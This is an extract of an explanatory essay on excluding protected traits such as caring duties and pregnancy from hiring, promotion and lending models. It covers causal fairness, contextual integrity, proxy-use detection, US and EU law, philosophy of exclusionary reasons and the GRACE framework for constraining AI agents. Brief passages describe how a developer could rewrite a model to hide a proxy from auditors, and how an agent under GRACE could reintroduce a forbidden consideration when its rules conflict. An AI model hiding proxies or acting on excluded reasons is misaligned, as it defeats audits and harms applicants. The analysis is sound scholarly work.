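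A rule that forbids only the direct path in the hiring example falls outside these assumptions, because the direct effect of caring is the same 20-point loss for everyone. Under that rule, the firm would fill its places with the 760 people who have no gap, of whom 40 are carers, and about 600 would succeed. No other policy that hires at least 40 carers does better. The dominance result is therefore strongest against counterfactual fairness, which forbids every path. For narrower rules, whether it holds depends on the details. If a gap were a good sign in carers and a bad sign in others, a common ranking would choose the wrong people in one of the groups.

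Supporters of causal rules can also question the standard used to compare policies, because the firm's total of 571 successes counts a carer who takes protected leave as a failure. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) argues that the utility function, which measures what a decision maker wants, may itself be unfair, and that constraining the policy may then leave only policies that seem unfair. Someone who believes that caring should not count may also reject the better policy in the lottery example on principle, because it uses separate cut-offs for carers and others. That objection is coherent, but it is a poor defence of a lottery that ignores everyone's qualifications.

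### What a permitted path can carry

Forbidding a causal path is closer to excluding a reason than removing a variable is. It restricts how caring can affect a score, whichever fields are involved, so an employer can count an employment gap as lost practice while ignoring the caring itself. But the consideration the employer meant to exclude can still affect the score through a permitted path.

In the model with no carer field, most of the deduction for a gap is a penalty for caring, and the carers' whole 11.4-point shortfall passes through the gap. If the employer labels the gap a resolving variable, this model shows no unresolved discrimination, even though it penalises people for probably being carers.

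*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* addresses this problem by limiting the size of a permitted effect. If business necessity justifies a path, the path's effect on the score must equal its effect on the real outcome. Here the gap may put carers at most 2.8 points behind, and the model fails because it exceeds that limit. The limit does not settle how much the path may affect decisions based on the score. If the firm hires only the 760 people without a gap, it hires 20% of carers and 90% of others, a difference of 70 percentage points from a path whose permitted effect on the score is 2.8 points. *Mind the Gap* (2024) therefore distinguishes a strong form of business necessity, which permits this extra effect of the cut-off, from a weak form, which does not.

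Some facts help predict whether an applicant is a carer but are not caused by caring. An only child with parents in their eighties is more likely than most people to be a carer, but caring did not cause her parents' age. Counterfactual fairness would therefore let a model use the parents' age to guess who is a carer. Kusner and colleagues reply that the list of protected traits should normally include the causes of any trait on it. For caring, that would mean adding the parents' age, the number of siblings and the applicant's sex, among many other facts.

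Even the 4 points deducted for the gap itself may reflect both lost practice and managers giving worse assignments to people returning from a career break. The employer may count the lost practice but should not hold the managers' behaviour against applicants. A skills test would let the developer measure lost practice separately and draw it as its own variable. Without that measurement, both effects share one arrow from the gap to success, so the employer can only permit both or forbid both.

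## Forbidding some uses of information and allowing others

An employer that needs to know about a pregnancy to arrange lighter duties needs a *use restriction*, a rule that lets it hold the fact but forbids it to consider the fact when choosing whom to promote. A use restriction distinguishes between the decisions a trait may affect, unlike causal rules, which distinguish between the routes by which a trait affects a single decision. Privacy scholars have a theory of why the same fact may be acceptable in one setting but not in another, and lenders in the United States have worked under use restrictions for decades.

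### How to judge a flow of information

The theory is *contextual integrity*, developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* describes it as perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, not secrecy. A flow is appropriate if it fits the norms of its social setting, such as healthcare or education. To check this, an evaluator has to specify five parameters: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the condition under which it is shared (the "transmission principle").

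Suppose a woman tells her doctor, and later the leave office at work, that she is pregnant. The office then passes its records to a model that scores staff for promotion.

| Parameter | To the doctor | To the leave office | To the promotion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Patient | Employee | Employee |
| Sender | Patient | Employee | Leave office |
| Recipient | Doctor | Leave office | Promotion team |
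| Information type | Pregnancy | Pregnancy and due date | Pregnancy and due date |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | As notice of leave | Without her knowledge |

The first two flows match what people expect of a clinic and a leave office. The third has a new recipient and a new transmission principle, so Nissenbaum would presume it is wrong. The presumption can be overturned, because some new flows are better than the norms they break. The evaluator weighs the interests of the people affected, then ethical and political values such as fairness and freedom, and finally the purposes of the setting.

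That last step is the distinctive one. In Nissenbaum's example, patients who fear their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of healthcare. Similarly, an employee who expects the leave office to pass on her news may keep quiet for as long as she can, which leaves the employer less time to arrange cover or move her off heavy work. This is a reason to object to the third flow, apart from her lost promotion.

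Nissenbaum's five parameters do not include how information is used. If a single personnel department arranges leave and also runs the promotion model, it may use leave records in the model without passing them to anyone. It is simpler to say that the department used the information for the wrong purpose than to treat its two roles as two recipients. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth parameter, since US privacy rules for health and financial data often mention it. Nissenbaum writes that she is "increasingly persuaded", because a company can get round limits on data flows by buying the company that holds the data.

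### When every input was allowed

Suppose that the leave office shares no information, and the promotion model receives only calendars, travel bookings and records of half-day absences. An employee who has begun to take regular half-days and has turned down a long flight in the autumn is more likely than her colleagues to be pregnant, and the model can lower her score on that basis. The employer received all of these records properly and nobody told it about a pregnancy, so no sender broke a norm.

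Nissenbaum illustrates this problem with the US retailer Target, which analysed purchases to identify pregnant customers. Under what she calls the prevailing logic, a company that lawfully holds purchase records may infer whatever it likes from them, and the inference needs no more protection than the records did. Common sense suggests instead that the norms for information about pregnancy should also cover purchases of the vitamins and toiletries that reveal it.

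She adopts neither as a general rule. An inferred fact is a separate type of information, and the evaluator has to judge its flow and use separately, however sound the statistics behind it. If the norm is that Facebook learns a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, inferring it from a list of friends is presumptively wrong. Sometimes the dangers of a product do justify tighter rules on its ingredients. After terrorists made bombs from ammonium nitrate fertiliser, the US government proposed requiring anyone who bought more than a set amount to register. By the same reasoning, an employer might have to keep travel bookings out of its promotion model, even though they are hardly secret.

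This answer works when somebody draws the conclusion explicitly, as Target's analysts did. But a promotion model can give lower scores to people with a certain pattern of half-days without ever producing a value labelled "pregnant", so there is no piece of information whose flow an evaluator could judge. Nissenbaum observes that machine learning can single people out without any such intermediate concept, but she sets the issue aside as speculative. She also acknowledges that the theory struggles with raw signals such as mouse clicks, because no norm applies to them until someone works out what they mean.

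### Programs that simulate ignorance

In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) start from the problem that a company with detailed records will always be able to infer some sensitive facts. They propose that its systems should "simulate ignorance" of a protected trait, either by not inferring it or by not letting the inference affect decisions. They call this *use privacy*.

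Their definition looks at the intermediate steps of a program, such as one branch of a decision tree. A step is a *proxy use* of the trait if it meets two conditions. The first is association. Write X for the result of the step, Z for the trait and H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The association is

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z),

which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. The second condition is influence. Take a person at random and replace the step's result with that of another random person, leaving everything else alone. The influence is the probability that the decision changes.

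The association must hold in both directions. A customer's full purchase history may reveal that she is pregnant, but her pregnancy does not reveal the full history, so the history as a whole scores low. Without this condition, almost every model with many inputs would count as using every trait.

Datta and colleagues look inside the program because its outputs can be misleading. In one example, a retailer advertises baby products to customers whose purchases indicate pregnancy, and also to customers who are not pregnant but never look at advertisements. Including the second group removes the correlation between pregnancy and being sent the advertisement, but the program still contains a step that detects pregnancy and acts on it.

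In the earlier hiring example, the association between a CV gap and caring is 0.22. With the carer field hidden and a cut-off of 0.70, the firm rejects everyone with a gap, so the influence of the gap is 0.36. Both figures are well above the threshold of 0.1 that Datta and colleagues used in their main experiment.

The detection procedure checks each step of the program and flags those whose association and influence both exceed their thresholds. A human judge then decides which flagged steps are improper. The repair procedure replaces each improper step, or part of it, with a constant, choosing the replacement that brings the association or influence below its threshold with the least loss of accuracy. It repeats this until no improper use remains.

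The main experiment used US census data on about 48,000 adults. Datta and colleagues took the role of a financial firm that wants to find people with high incomes without using marital status, so they withheld that field and trained a decision tree. The tree relied on relationship status, a more detailed version of marital status. They removed that field and retrained. The new tree contained another proxy for marital status, a step that combined sex with being 31 or younger and having capital losses of no more than $1,882.50. Deleting those three fields too could have damaged the model. The repair procedure removed the step and left most of the tree unchanged.

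In a second experiment, researchers planted a predictor of students' alcohol use inside a model that forecast grades. The detector found it every time. The share of forecasts that changed after repair rose in proportion to the planted predictor's influence, so removing minor violations changed few forecasts.

### What the human judge has to decide

The procedure cannot determine which uses are improper. When Datta and colleagues modelled school grades, it flagged short study time as a proxy for drinking, which they considered a proper use because studying is clearly relevant to grades. In a model for targeting credit card advertisements, with health as the protected trait, it flagged a step that counted against people with more children. They thought a judge might reject that step, but they accepted a step based on income.

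These cases are easy because the judge can approve or reject the whole step, but the CV gap is harder. For example, two firms might both reject everyone with a gap. The first is the firm in the hiring example, whose deduction for a gap is mostly a penalty for caring. The second uses the model copied from recruiters who ignored caring. That model deducts only the 4 points for rusty skills, but the firm has set a stricter cut-off of 0.78, which nobody with a gap can reach. The association is 0.22 and the influence 0.36 at both firms, so the detector gives the same result for both.

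The judge would have to know why each model gives the gap the weight it does to tell the models apart, and the two measures do not show this. The repair replaces the gap with a constant, which also loses the same legitimate information about skills as deleting the field. Use privacy therefore works well for finding steps that deserve scrutiny, but it does not settle how much of a mixed signal an employer may count.

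### What lenders may count

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Act forbids lenders to discriminate by sex, marital status and several other characteristics. The regulation's current *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* generally allows a lender to consider any information it obtains, as long as the lender does not use it to discriminate. It also forbids lenders to "make assumptions or use aggregate statistics" about how likely any category of people is to have or raise children, or to lose income as a result.

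The preceding section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) bars lenders from asking about birth control or plans for children. Lenders may ask about the number and ages of an applicant's dependants and what they cost, provided they do so regardless of sex or marital status. A lender can therefore consider an applicant's current nursery fees, but not the possibility that she will have a baby next year. It may also consider how long her income is likely to continue, but must judge part-time earnings by her actual circumstances, not group statistics.

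This rule is hard to apply to a scoring model, which works entirely from group statistics. Suppose people of about 30 who have just moved to a larger flat miss slightly more payments, partly because some of them have a baby and lose pay. If a model uses this pattern to charge them more, it uses an aggregate statistic related to childbearing, which the wording of the rule seems to forbid, even though nothing in the model mentions children. To enforce the rule, a regulator would first have to find out why the pattern predicts missed payments.

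A second rule, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, generally bars lenders from using medical information to decide who gets credit, with an exception for financial facts such as debts, income and benefits. A lender using the exception must treat a medical debt no worse than a comparable debt of another kind, and must not consider the person's condition, treatment or prognosis. If an applicant is 90 days late in paying both a hospital and a shop, the lender may count both debts against her, but it may not reason that the hospital bill suggests cancer and that cancer patients often stop work. A model that gives hospital debts more weight than shop debts of the same size and lateness would break this rule. An auditor could check for this with a simple comparison, which is possible for few other use restrictions.

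The CFPB has acted to change both rules. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have stopped lenders from considering most medical debts. A federal court in Texas struck it down that July, leaving the older exception in place. In April 2026, under new leadership, the agency amended Regulation B. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removes the "effects test", under which a neutral lending practice could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group without sufficient justification. The regulation now treats neutral criteria as unlawful proxies only if a lender designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people on protected grounds. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's edition of the *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*.

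The CFPB argued that the Act's text refers to discrimination and never to effects. It also worried that the old test pushed lenders to consider protected characteristics when designing policies, and discouraged innovation. Opponents replied that intent is hard to prove, especially when an automated model makes the assessment. That objection is strong for the proxies described here, because a model can learn them without anyone intending it to. The Fair Housing Act still allows claims based on effects for home loans, as do some state laws, so *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* (National Mortgage News) slightly overstates the change when it reports that lenders could no longer be penalised for unintentional discrimination by algorithms.

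The amendment kept the ban on statistics about childbearing, which does not mention intention. That ban may now protect likely parents from a scoring model better than the general ban on sex discrimination does, although a court could read the new intention requirement into it. Two lawsuits challenge the amendment. In *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), filed in May, the National Fair Housing Alliance argues that the amendment contradicts fifty years of consistent authority. Two other organisations sued in Massachusetts in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

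### Inferred health data in Europe

European law relies less on intention. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing health data, which it defines to include information that reveals a person's state of health, unless an exception applies. One exception covers processing that an employer needs to do to meet its duties under employment law. A leave office can therefore record an employee's pregnancy, but the exception does not cover using that record to score the employee for promotion.

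The EU's Court of Justice has applied these protections to inferences. In 2022 it considered a Lithuanian law that required some officials to publish declarations naming their partners. It held that a partner's name can reveal sexual orientation and so needs the stricter protection that the GDPR also gives to health data. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is wrong, and even if the company was not trying to obtain it. In 2024 it ruled that online pharmacy orders are health data even when the medicine needs no prescription and the customer might be buying it for someone else.

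The pharmacy ruling extends the protection for an illness to the purchase that suggests it, as Nissenbaum said common sense does. It also avoids the difficulty with models that never produce an explicit conclusion. The prohibition covers the revealing input, so no one has to find the word "pregnant" inside the model.

The court's reasoning could apply too broadly. A CV gap, a change of career or a preference for working from home sometimes reveals an illness, so the reasoning, taken to its limit, would turn most job applications into health data. The rulings set no threshold for how likely an inference must be before a clue counts as revealing. Caring duties are also hard to fit into this approach, because the GDPR does not list them among its specially protected data. A note that an employee nurses her mother is health data about the mother but probably not about the employee, whom the model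 would penalise.

### Who sets the norms

Contextual integrity begins with a presumption in favour of established norms, because Nissenbaum thinks they are usually a settled compromise between many interests. She concedes that critics may find this naive, since some practices became established because they suited powerful people. For example, in the early 1970s the school board in Cleveland, Ohio, made pregnant teachers take unpaid leave from five months before the birth. A teacher who reported her pregnancy gave the expected information to the expected recipient, and the board used it as everyone knew it would. The Supreme Court struck down the policy in 1974. To criticise such a practice, a supporter of the theory must rely on its later steps, which weigh interests, values and purposes.

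When a setting is too new to have norms, the judgment also has to rest on those steps alone. A fitness tracker that can detect a developing joint problem from someone's gait, for example, has no obvious predecessor. Nissenbaum recommends mapping the information flows and then going straight to the evaluation, which she admits is "messy, uncertain, and burdensome". People will also disagree about what the setting is for. An employer may see hiring as a way to get work done cheaply, while an applicant sees it as how people gain a livelihood, and the two views lead to different verdicts on forecasting leave. The French dispute over benefit data depends on a similar disagreement about whether inspections are part of the task of paying benefits.

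Datta and colleagues let a human judge decide which uses of information to forbid, and suggest that in a large company this might be a privacy compliance team of lawyers, ethicists and engineers. But such a team works for the firm that gains from the penalty, so a legislature or regulator is better placed to decide. The lending rules show that they can write usable answers for particular facts, though a new administration can withdraw some of those answers.

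### Policing a use inside a trained model

Even when people agree on which uses are improper, someone has to find them. Datta and colleagues' method requires full access to the model and a data set that records the trait. Shops and employers seldom record pregnancy, so an auditor may have to infer it to check that the model does not infer it. Datta and colleagues argue that the theory allows this because the auditor's purpose is different. They also assume that the company does not try to evade the audit.

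That assumption matters because Datta and colleagues also prove that no definition of proxy use based only on what a program computes can satisfy all four of their reasonable conditions. Two of these are that replacing a trait with a perfect predictor of it should not change the verdict, and that a program whose inputs are unrelated to the trait should never count as using it. Their definition therefore depends on how the program is written, and two programs that make identical decisions can receive different verdicts. A developer who wanted to hide a proxy could rewrite the model until no single step looked suspicious.

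An honest developer can produce the same result by accident. In the hiring example, enough weak signals of caring together restore the carers' full disadvantage, even if each is too weak to pass the threshold alone. To catch this, the detector has to test combinations of fields, and a linear model with 30 fields has about a billion. Datta and colleagues say that a deep neural network written out as a program of this kind would be prohibitively large, and leave such models to future work. Auditors of those models mostly have to rely on counterfactual tests, which do not require reading the program.

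## Excluding a reason from deliberation

The remedies described so far restrict the data a model uses, the paths by which a trait affects a score, or the purposes that information may serve. A human recruiter usually gets a simpler instruction not to count caring duties against anyone. She may know about them, but she must leave them out of one decision. Philosophers have argued for fifty years about what such an instruction requires and whether people can follow it. Their arguments help show what a developer would have to specify for a machine.

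### Colin's promise

The debate began with Joseph Raz's *Practical Reason and Norms* (1999), first published in 1975. In Raz's example, Colin promises his wife that in decisions about their son's education he will act only for the boy's interests and disregard all other reasons. He must then decide whether to send his son to a fee-paying school. If he does, he will have to keep his job and give up a book he badly wants to write. Other parents may follow his example, including some who cannot afford the fees. The promise rules out both considerations, although only the first concerns Colin's own interests.

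Raz calls ordinary considerations for or against an action first-order reasons. The promise is a second-order reason, because it concerns which first-order reasons Colin may act on. Raz calls it an exclusionary reason because it is a reason not to act on some of them. Suppose that all the first-order reasons together favour the state school, but only because of the book. The reasons that are not excluded favour the fee-paying school, so on the usual reading of Raz, Colin ought to send his son there.

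Excluding a reason differs from three other things that can stop it from settling a decision:

| What happens to the reason | Colin and his book | A recruiter and an applicant's caring duties |
|---|---|---|
| Something outweighs it | The boy's needs matter more, though a more important book might have won | Strong skills make up for the absences she expects |
| It has no weight | Colin no longer wants to write | The applicant's mother has recovered and needs no care |
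| The person does not know of it | Colin has not realised that the fees would tie him to his job | The application form does not ask about caring |
| The person does not act on it | Colin knows about the book and decides without it | She knows about the caring and ranks applicants without it |

Whiting, in *Against Second-Order Reasons*, uses regret to separate some of these cases. If Colin keeps his promise, he can still be sorry about the book, just as he could if his son's needs had outweighed it. If he no longer wanted to write, he would have nothing to be sorry about. Similarly, an employer who hires a carer and then has to cover a three-month absence bears a real cost, even though the rule against counting caring duties forbids the employer to avoid that cost by turning carers away.

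A person can know about a reason and still exclude it from a decision. Raz saw nothing wrong with someone working through the excluded arguments as an exercise, as long as he did not act on them. A recruiter can therefore follow the rule even if she sees the caring field, and removing that field from a model's inputs does not guarantee that the model will follow it.

An exclusionary reason also applies only to some decisions. Colin's promise covers only decisions about his son's education, so he may still consider the book when he decides whether to accept a promotion. The ban on considering a pregnancy likewise applies only to decisions such as promotion.

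### Whether people can choose their reasons

Whiting argues that second-order reasons do not exist. He starts from the principle that a fact can be a reason for doing something only if a person could do it for that reason. In his version of the example, Kelly has promised her partner that she will choose their daughter's school on educational grounds. For the promise to be a second-order reason, Kelly would have to be able to act on educational grounds *because* of the promise. Whiting thinks that acting for a reason is not something a person can do for a further reason.

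Whiting supports this with a point about credit. Suppose Kelly cares about her daughter's education only because she wants to keep her promise, and she picks the best school. People who do the right thing for a good reason deserve credit, but Kelly doesn't seem to deserve any for her choice. He concludes that she did not act for the educational reason. The promise may have led her to attend to educational matters, but directing one's attention is an ordinary act, and people have ordinary first-order reasons for it.

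Sekine (2026, *In Defence of Second-Order Reasons*) replies that the example does not generalise. If love for her daughter led Kelly to choose the school on educational grounds, she would also be acting on one reason because of another, and she would deserve credit. Whiting's argument therefore rules out, at most, some second-order reasons. Sekine accepts that people cannot simply choose their motives, but points out that they can control them indirectly by choosing what to attend to. He discusses an experiment in which many judges were influenced by evidence they had themselves ruled inadmissible, though some apparently were not. Keeling (2023, *Responding to second‐order reasons*) also defends second-order reasons and gives an account of how a person can respond to one.

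Whiting's examples fit the hiring rule poorly, because Kelly has promised to act *on* certain grounds, whereas a recruiter only has to exclude one ground from her decision. Kiesewetter (2024) explains in *Exclusionary Reasons and the Balancing View of Ought* that a person can conform to an exclusionary reason either by not doing the act or by doing it for some other reason. So the recruiter may rank a carer lower for lacking a licence, and it doesn't matter whether she ignores the fact that the candidate is a carer out of fairness or fear of a lawsuit. Even if Whiting is right, an employer can still tell her to score the skills test first and not to read the section about family, because his objection doesn't apply to instructions about what to do.

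### Disqualifying a reason from one kind of choice

Adams, in *In defense of exclusionary reasons*, accepts much of the criticism of Raz and explains exclusion in terms of justification instead of motives: an excluded reason no longer helps to justify a particular kind of choice. His model is the rule in US criminal trials that keeps out evidence obtained in violation of a defendant's rights. A genuine confession that the police obtained illegally may be excellent evidence of guilt, unlike a faked one, which is worthless, but the jury must not use it to convict.

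The same contrast applies to complaints about a hiring score. A carer may object that the forecast of her absences is wrong, as with a faked confession. Or she may accept the forecast but object to its use in choosing whom to hire. More accurate data would resolve only the first complaint.

Critics doubt that a rule can stop a real consideration from counting. The legal philosopher Michael Moore objected that people have no such "sovereignty over morality". In an example Adams discusses, a driver sees an injured animal beside a road where stopping is illegal. The animal's suffering matters whatever the law says. Adams replies that the law disqualifies the suffering only as a ground for stopping legally, but that it's still a reason for the driver to leave at the next exit or call animal control.

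This reply depends heavily on how someone describes the choice. Adams admits that the same facts can look different under another description, and that picking the right one takes judgement. If an employer describes its decision as "predicting who will attend", caring duties are relevant. If it describes the decision as "giving applicants a fair chance of a job", it has a reason to leave those duties out. The description has to come from the norm, because an employer free to choose its own could always pick one that makes the trait relevant.

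### Adjusting the weight instead

Perry (1989), in *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory*, proposes more generally that a second-order reason can be a reason to give a consideration more or less weight than one otherwise would. Exclusion is the special case in which the weight is zero. In the hiring example, a developer could easily apply this by fitting the model with the carer field and then reducing the 20-point deduction for caring. Halving it would still leave a carer with a CV gap at 0.66, below the cut-off of 0.70.

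But Perry limits the idea to people who are unsure of their own judgement. It would suit a recruiter who knows she overestimates how often carers are away. Once her estimates became accurate, she would have no reason to discount them, but the rule against counting caring duties would still apply. Such a rule also excludes a reason entirely, rather than reducing its weight. Adams observes that a teacher's feelings about a student, however strong, cannot justify changing a grade even slightly.

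Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that deliberation never needs exclusionary reasons. Even if that is true, employers still have to obey rules that forbid decisions on certain grounds, and the question of how to write those rules remains.

### Why applicants may be owed the exclusion

Adams says that fair treatment partly means excluding irrelevant features, such as religion when a government hires staff. Caring duties help predict attendance, so excluding them needs a different argument. Sophia Moreau offers one in *Faces of Inequality* (2020). She argues that people are sometimes entitled to "deliberative freedom", which means deciding how to live without having to treat certain traits, or other people's assumptions about them, as drawbacks. A woman deciding whether to take in her sick father should not have to consider how it might affect her future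 job applications.

Shiffrin (2020), in *Burdens On Deliberative Freedom*, identifies two burdens in this account. Other people's assumptions can narrow someone's choices, and can also force her to keep thinking about how her identity figures in their decisions. An employer's scoring model could impose the second burden even if it did not penalise carers, because an applicant who cannot tell how the model treats an employment gap still has to worry about how to present hers. Moreau's argument therefore supports both excluding a reason and telling applicants that the employer has excluded it.

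Hellman (2020), in *Moreau’s Pluralism about Discrimination*, explains that the loss of this freedom is only one of the wrongs in Moreau's theory, alongside unfair subordination and denial of access to basic goods. Sangiovanni, in *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination*, argues that losing this freedom provides no separate ground for objecting to discrimination. One difficulty is that every job requirement turns some fact about a person into a disadvantage. A surgeon whose hands shake has to consider that when planning a career, and no hospital wrongs her by refusing to let her operate. Moreau accepts that people have a right to this freedom only in some circumstances. Showing that carers have this right requires a further argument, such as the one for sharing the cost of raising children.

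### A rule that takes another rule out of play

The philosopher John Horty developed a formal logic of reasons in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). A default is a rule that normally holds but can fail. A basic theory has the form ⟨W, D, <⟩, where W is a set of facts, D is a set of defaults leading from facts to conclusions, and < is an ordering that determines which default has priority when two conflict. Horty adds statements of the form Out(d), meaning that default d is excluded from consideration. A default can support its conclusion only if its condition holds and nothing establishes that it is excluded.

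A simple hiring policy might contain three defaults:

d1: long gap → rank lower

d2: no licence → rank lower

d3: gap spent caring → Out(d1)

| Applicant with a long gap | Defaults that count against the applicant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Travelled, has a licence | d1 | Ranked lower |
| Cared for a parent, has a licence | None | Not ranked lower |
| Cared for a parent, has no licence | d2 | Ranked lower |

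The third applicant's missing licence still counts, because d3 removes only one rule. The employer can also still use the gap for other purposes, such as a default that offers a refresher course to anyone with a long gap. Whiting notes that Horty treats exclusion as removing a reason's force, which is not what Raz meant, but the result is the same for ranking applicants.

The policy is still too crude for the CV gap in the hiring example. It protects only carers who disclose why they had a gap, and it ignores any skills they lost. A better version would replace d1 with two defaults. One would lead from a gap to rusty skills and a 4-point deduction, and the other from a gap to probable caring duties, expected absences and a 12.3-point deduction. Excluding the second default for everyone would remove the penalty for caring but keep the deduction for lost skills, and no one would have to say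 what they did during the gap.

### What GRACE can represent

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) builds on Horty's logic to constrain AI agents. GRACE surrounds an existing agent with separate parts, including a "moral module" that applies defaults to the situation to work out which types of action are permissible. The agent then picks the most useful action of a permitted type, and a "guard" checks the action before it takes effect.

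Their example is an AI therapist with a default that protects private data. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The module protects his location, which prevents the therapist from getting help. A human adviser objects that it should have reported the risk, and the module adds a default for reporting foreseeable harm that takes priority over privacy.

The theory that Jahn and colleagues define has facts, defaults and priorities, but no equivalent of Out(d). Priorities can handle the licence example if the missing licence takes priority over caring, and caring over the gap. They fail in a slightly richer policy. Suppose a weak test result counts against an applicant, an excellent reference counts in the applicant's favour, and the employer wants these results:

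1. A gap spent caring does not lower an applicant's rank, so caring must have priority over the gap.
2. A weak test result still lowers that carer's rank, so the test must have priority over caring.
3. For other applicants, a gap matters more than an excellent reference, so the gap must have priority over the reference.
4. An excellent reference makes up for a weak test result, so the reference must have priority over the test.

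These priorities form a circle, so no fixed order can satisfy all four. Excluding the gap default for carers removes the first two requirements and breaks the circle. A points system could also avoid the problem by giving carers back exactly the points they lose for the gap.

A GRACE designer could instead write the exception into the default, as "long gap not spent caring → rank lower". That gives the right results here, but the designer has to repeat the exception in every default that caring might affect. In Horty's logic, exclusion is the conclusion of a default, so another default can set it aside in an exceptional case.

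A harder problem is that the guard can check what an agent does but not why. Jahn and colleagues define types of action by sequences of actions and states of the environment. "Ranked an applicant fortieth" fits this definition, but "ranked her fortieth because she is a carer" does not, since the same ranking could be based on her test result. They mention that the moral module could hide sensitive observations from the agent, but this only withholds a field and leaves the proxies in place. If two conflicting defaults have no order of priority, the agent may choose between them according to its own goal. An agent built to maximise attendance could then take caring into account again.

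GRACE can therefore express some results of excluding a reason, but it has no direct way to state the exclusion or enforce it inside the agent. Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept implementations and are still developing the full system.

### What a written rule has to name

A specification has to name the *consideration* to be excluded, because excluding a list of fields still allows the use of proxies. It also has to make clear whether the exclusion covers the trait's consequences. If an employer may not count caring but may count "expected absence", most of the 20-point deduction will return as a deduction for expected absence. Colin's promise avoids this by naming the only reasons he may act on. An employer could likewise allow only evidence of skill, but it would still have to decide how far a CV gap is evidence of skill.

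The *decision* comes next, and calling it "hiring" may be too vague if the employer uses one score to choose whom to interview and another to plan cover for absences.

The specification must also give the direction in which the consideration may not count. Under Moreau's argument, an employer may not count caring against an applicant, but may count it in the applicant's favour or use a lower cut-off for carers. A rule against giving the trait any weight would also forbid favouring carers in these ways. Averaging out the trait follows this stricter rule.

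*Exceptions* are the hardest part to write in advance. Adams thinks an excluded reason should prevail when it is strong enough to outweigh the case for making the choice in the usual way at all, as when a soldier is ordered to commit an atrocity. Perry suggests that a person might stop deferring to an authority once she is sufficiently certain it has made a mistake. People can recognise such cases when they meet them, but a scoring model applies whatever exceptions its developers gave it. The law on pregnancy and family status also contains exceptions.

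For the hiring example, the rule might read as follows:

*When ranking applicants for interview, the employer may not lower anyone's place because that person has, had or may come to have caring duties, or because of absences expected to result from them. It may use these facts to plan leave and working hours. The only exceptions are those listed below.*

### When nothing deliberates

A model that maps an applicant's data to a score has no motives, so it cannot refrain from acting on a reason in Raz's sense. The employer and the developers can, and an exclusionary reason can apply to their choice of target, data and fitting method. Whiting's objection has little force here. Even if people cannot choose their own motives, a developer can choose one function over another because it gives caring no weight.

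The employer cannot avoid the rule by saying that it considered only the score. Suppose Colin asks an adviser to pick the school, and the adviser takes Colin's book into account. If Colin knows this and follows the advice, he has broken his promise. If he does not know, he has not acted on the book himself, but it may still have determined which school his son attends. On Adams's account, if the permitted reasons do not support the choice, it is unjustified whether or not Colin knew.

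That suggests a test for a fitted function. Let f(x) be the actual score of someone with data x, and f*(x) the score the same method would have produced if the trait had made no difference to the target. The excluded reason has no influence on the ranking if f and f* put everyone in the same order. In the hiring example, f deducts 16.3 points for a gap and f* deducts 4. Estimating f* has the same difficulties as averaging out and causal methods.

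The test can miss a forbidden reason that has not yet changed anyone's position in the ranking. If the CV gap is the only field, f and f* both rank everyone without a gap above everyone with one. A firm hiring 760 people would choose the same applicants under either, even though its model penalises likely carers. Suppose the firm then adds a skills test, unrelated to caring, and an applicant with a gap scores 10 points more on it than a rival without one. She finishes 6 points ahead under f* but 6.3 points behind under f. The model broke a rule about reasons from the start, but it would have broken a rule about rankings only once the firm added the skills test.

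## How pregnancy and family-status law defines the forbidden reason

Legislatures and courts have been writing rules of this kind for employers since the 1960s. Some rules name forbidden grounds, some limit what an employer may ask, and others require an employer to act on what it has been told. Most predate statistical scoring, but they also bind employers who use it.

### Forbidden grounds

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to reject people because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Caring for children is not on the list, which made Ida Phillips's case difficult. In 1966 the manufacturer Martin Marietta told her it was not accepting applications from women with pre-school children, though it employed men with children of that age. Women made up 70–75% of applicants for the job she wanted, assembly trainee, and 75–80% of the people hired. The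 appeals court found no discrimination against women. The United States' *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corporation Brief Amicus Curiae* quotes the court's description of the company's criterion as a "two-pronged qualification", being a woman with pre-school children.

In 1971 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reasoning because Martin Marietta had one hiring policy for mothers of young children and another for fathers. The forbidden reason was sex in combination with parenthood, not parenthood alone. A company that refused all parents of young children would have treated both sexes the same. The AMS model in Austria resembles Martin Marietta's policy because it lowered scores for care duties only if the job seeker was a woman. A developer can accidentally produce the same pattern by fitting a flexible model to records in which mothers took more leave than fathers.

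At the midpoint of each range in the company's hiring figures, women were about 30% more likely than men to get the job. An audit that compared only men and women would have found nothing wrong, because it would have counted mothers of young children with all other women.

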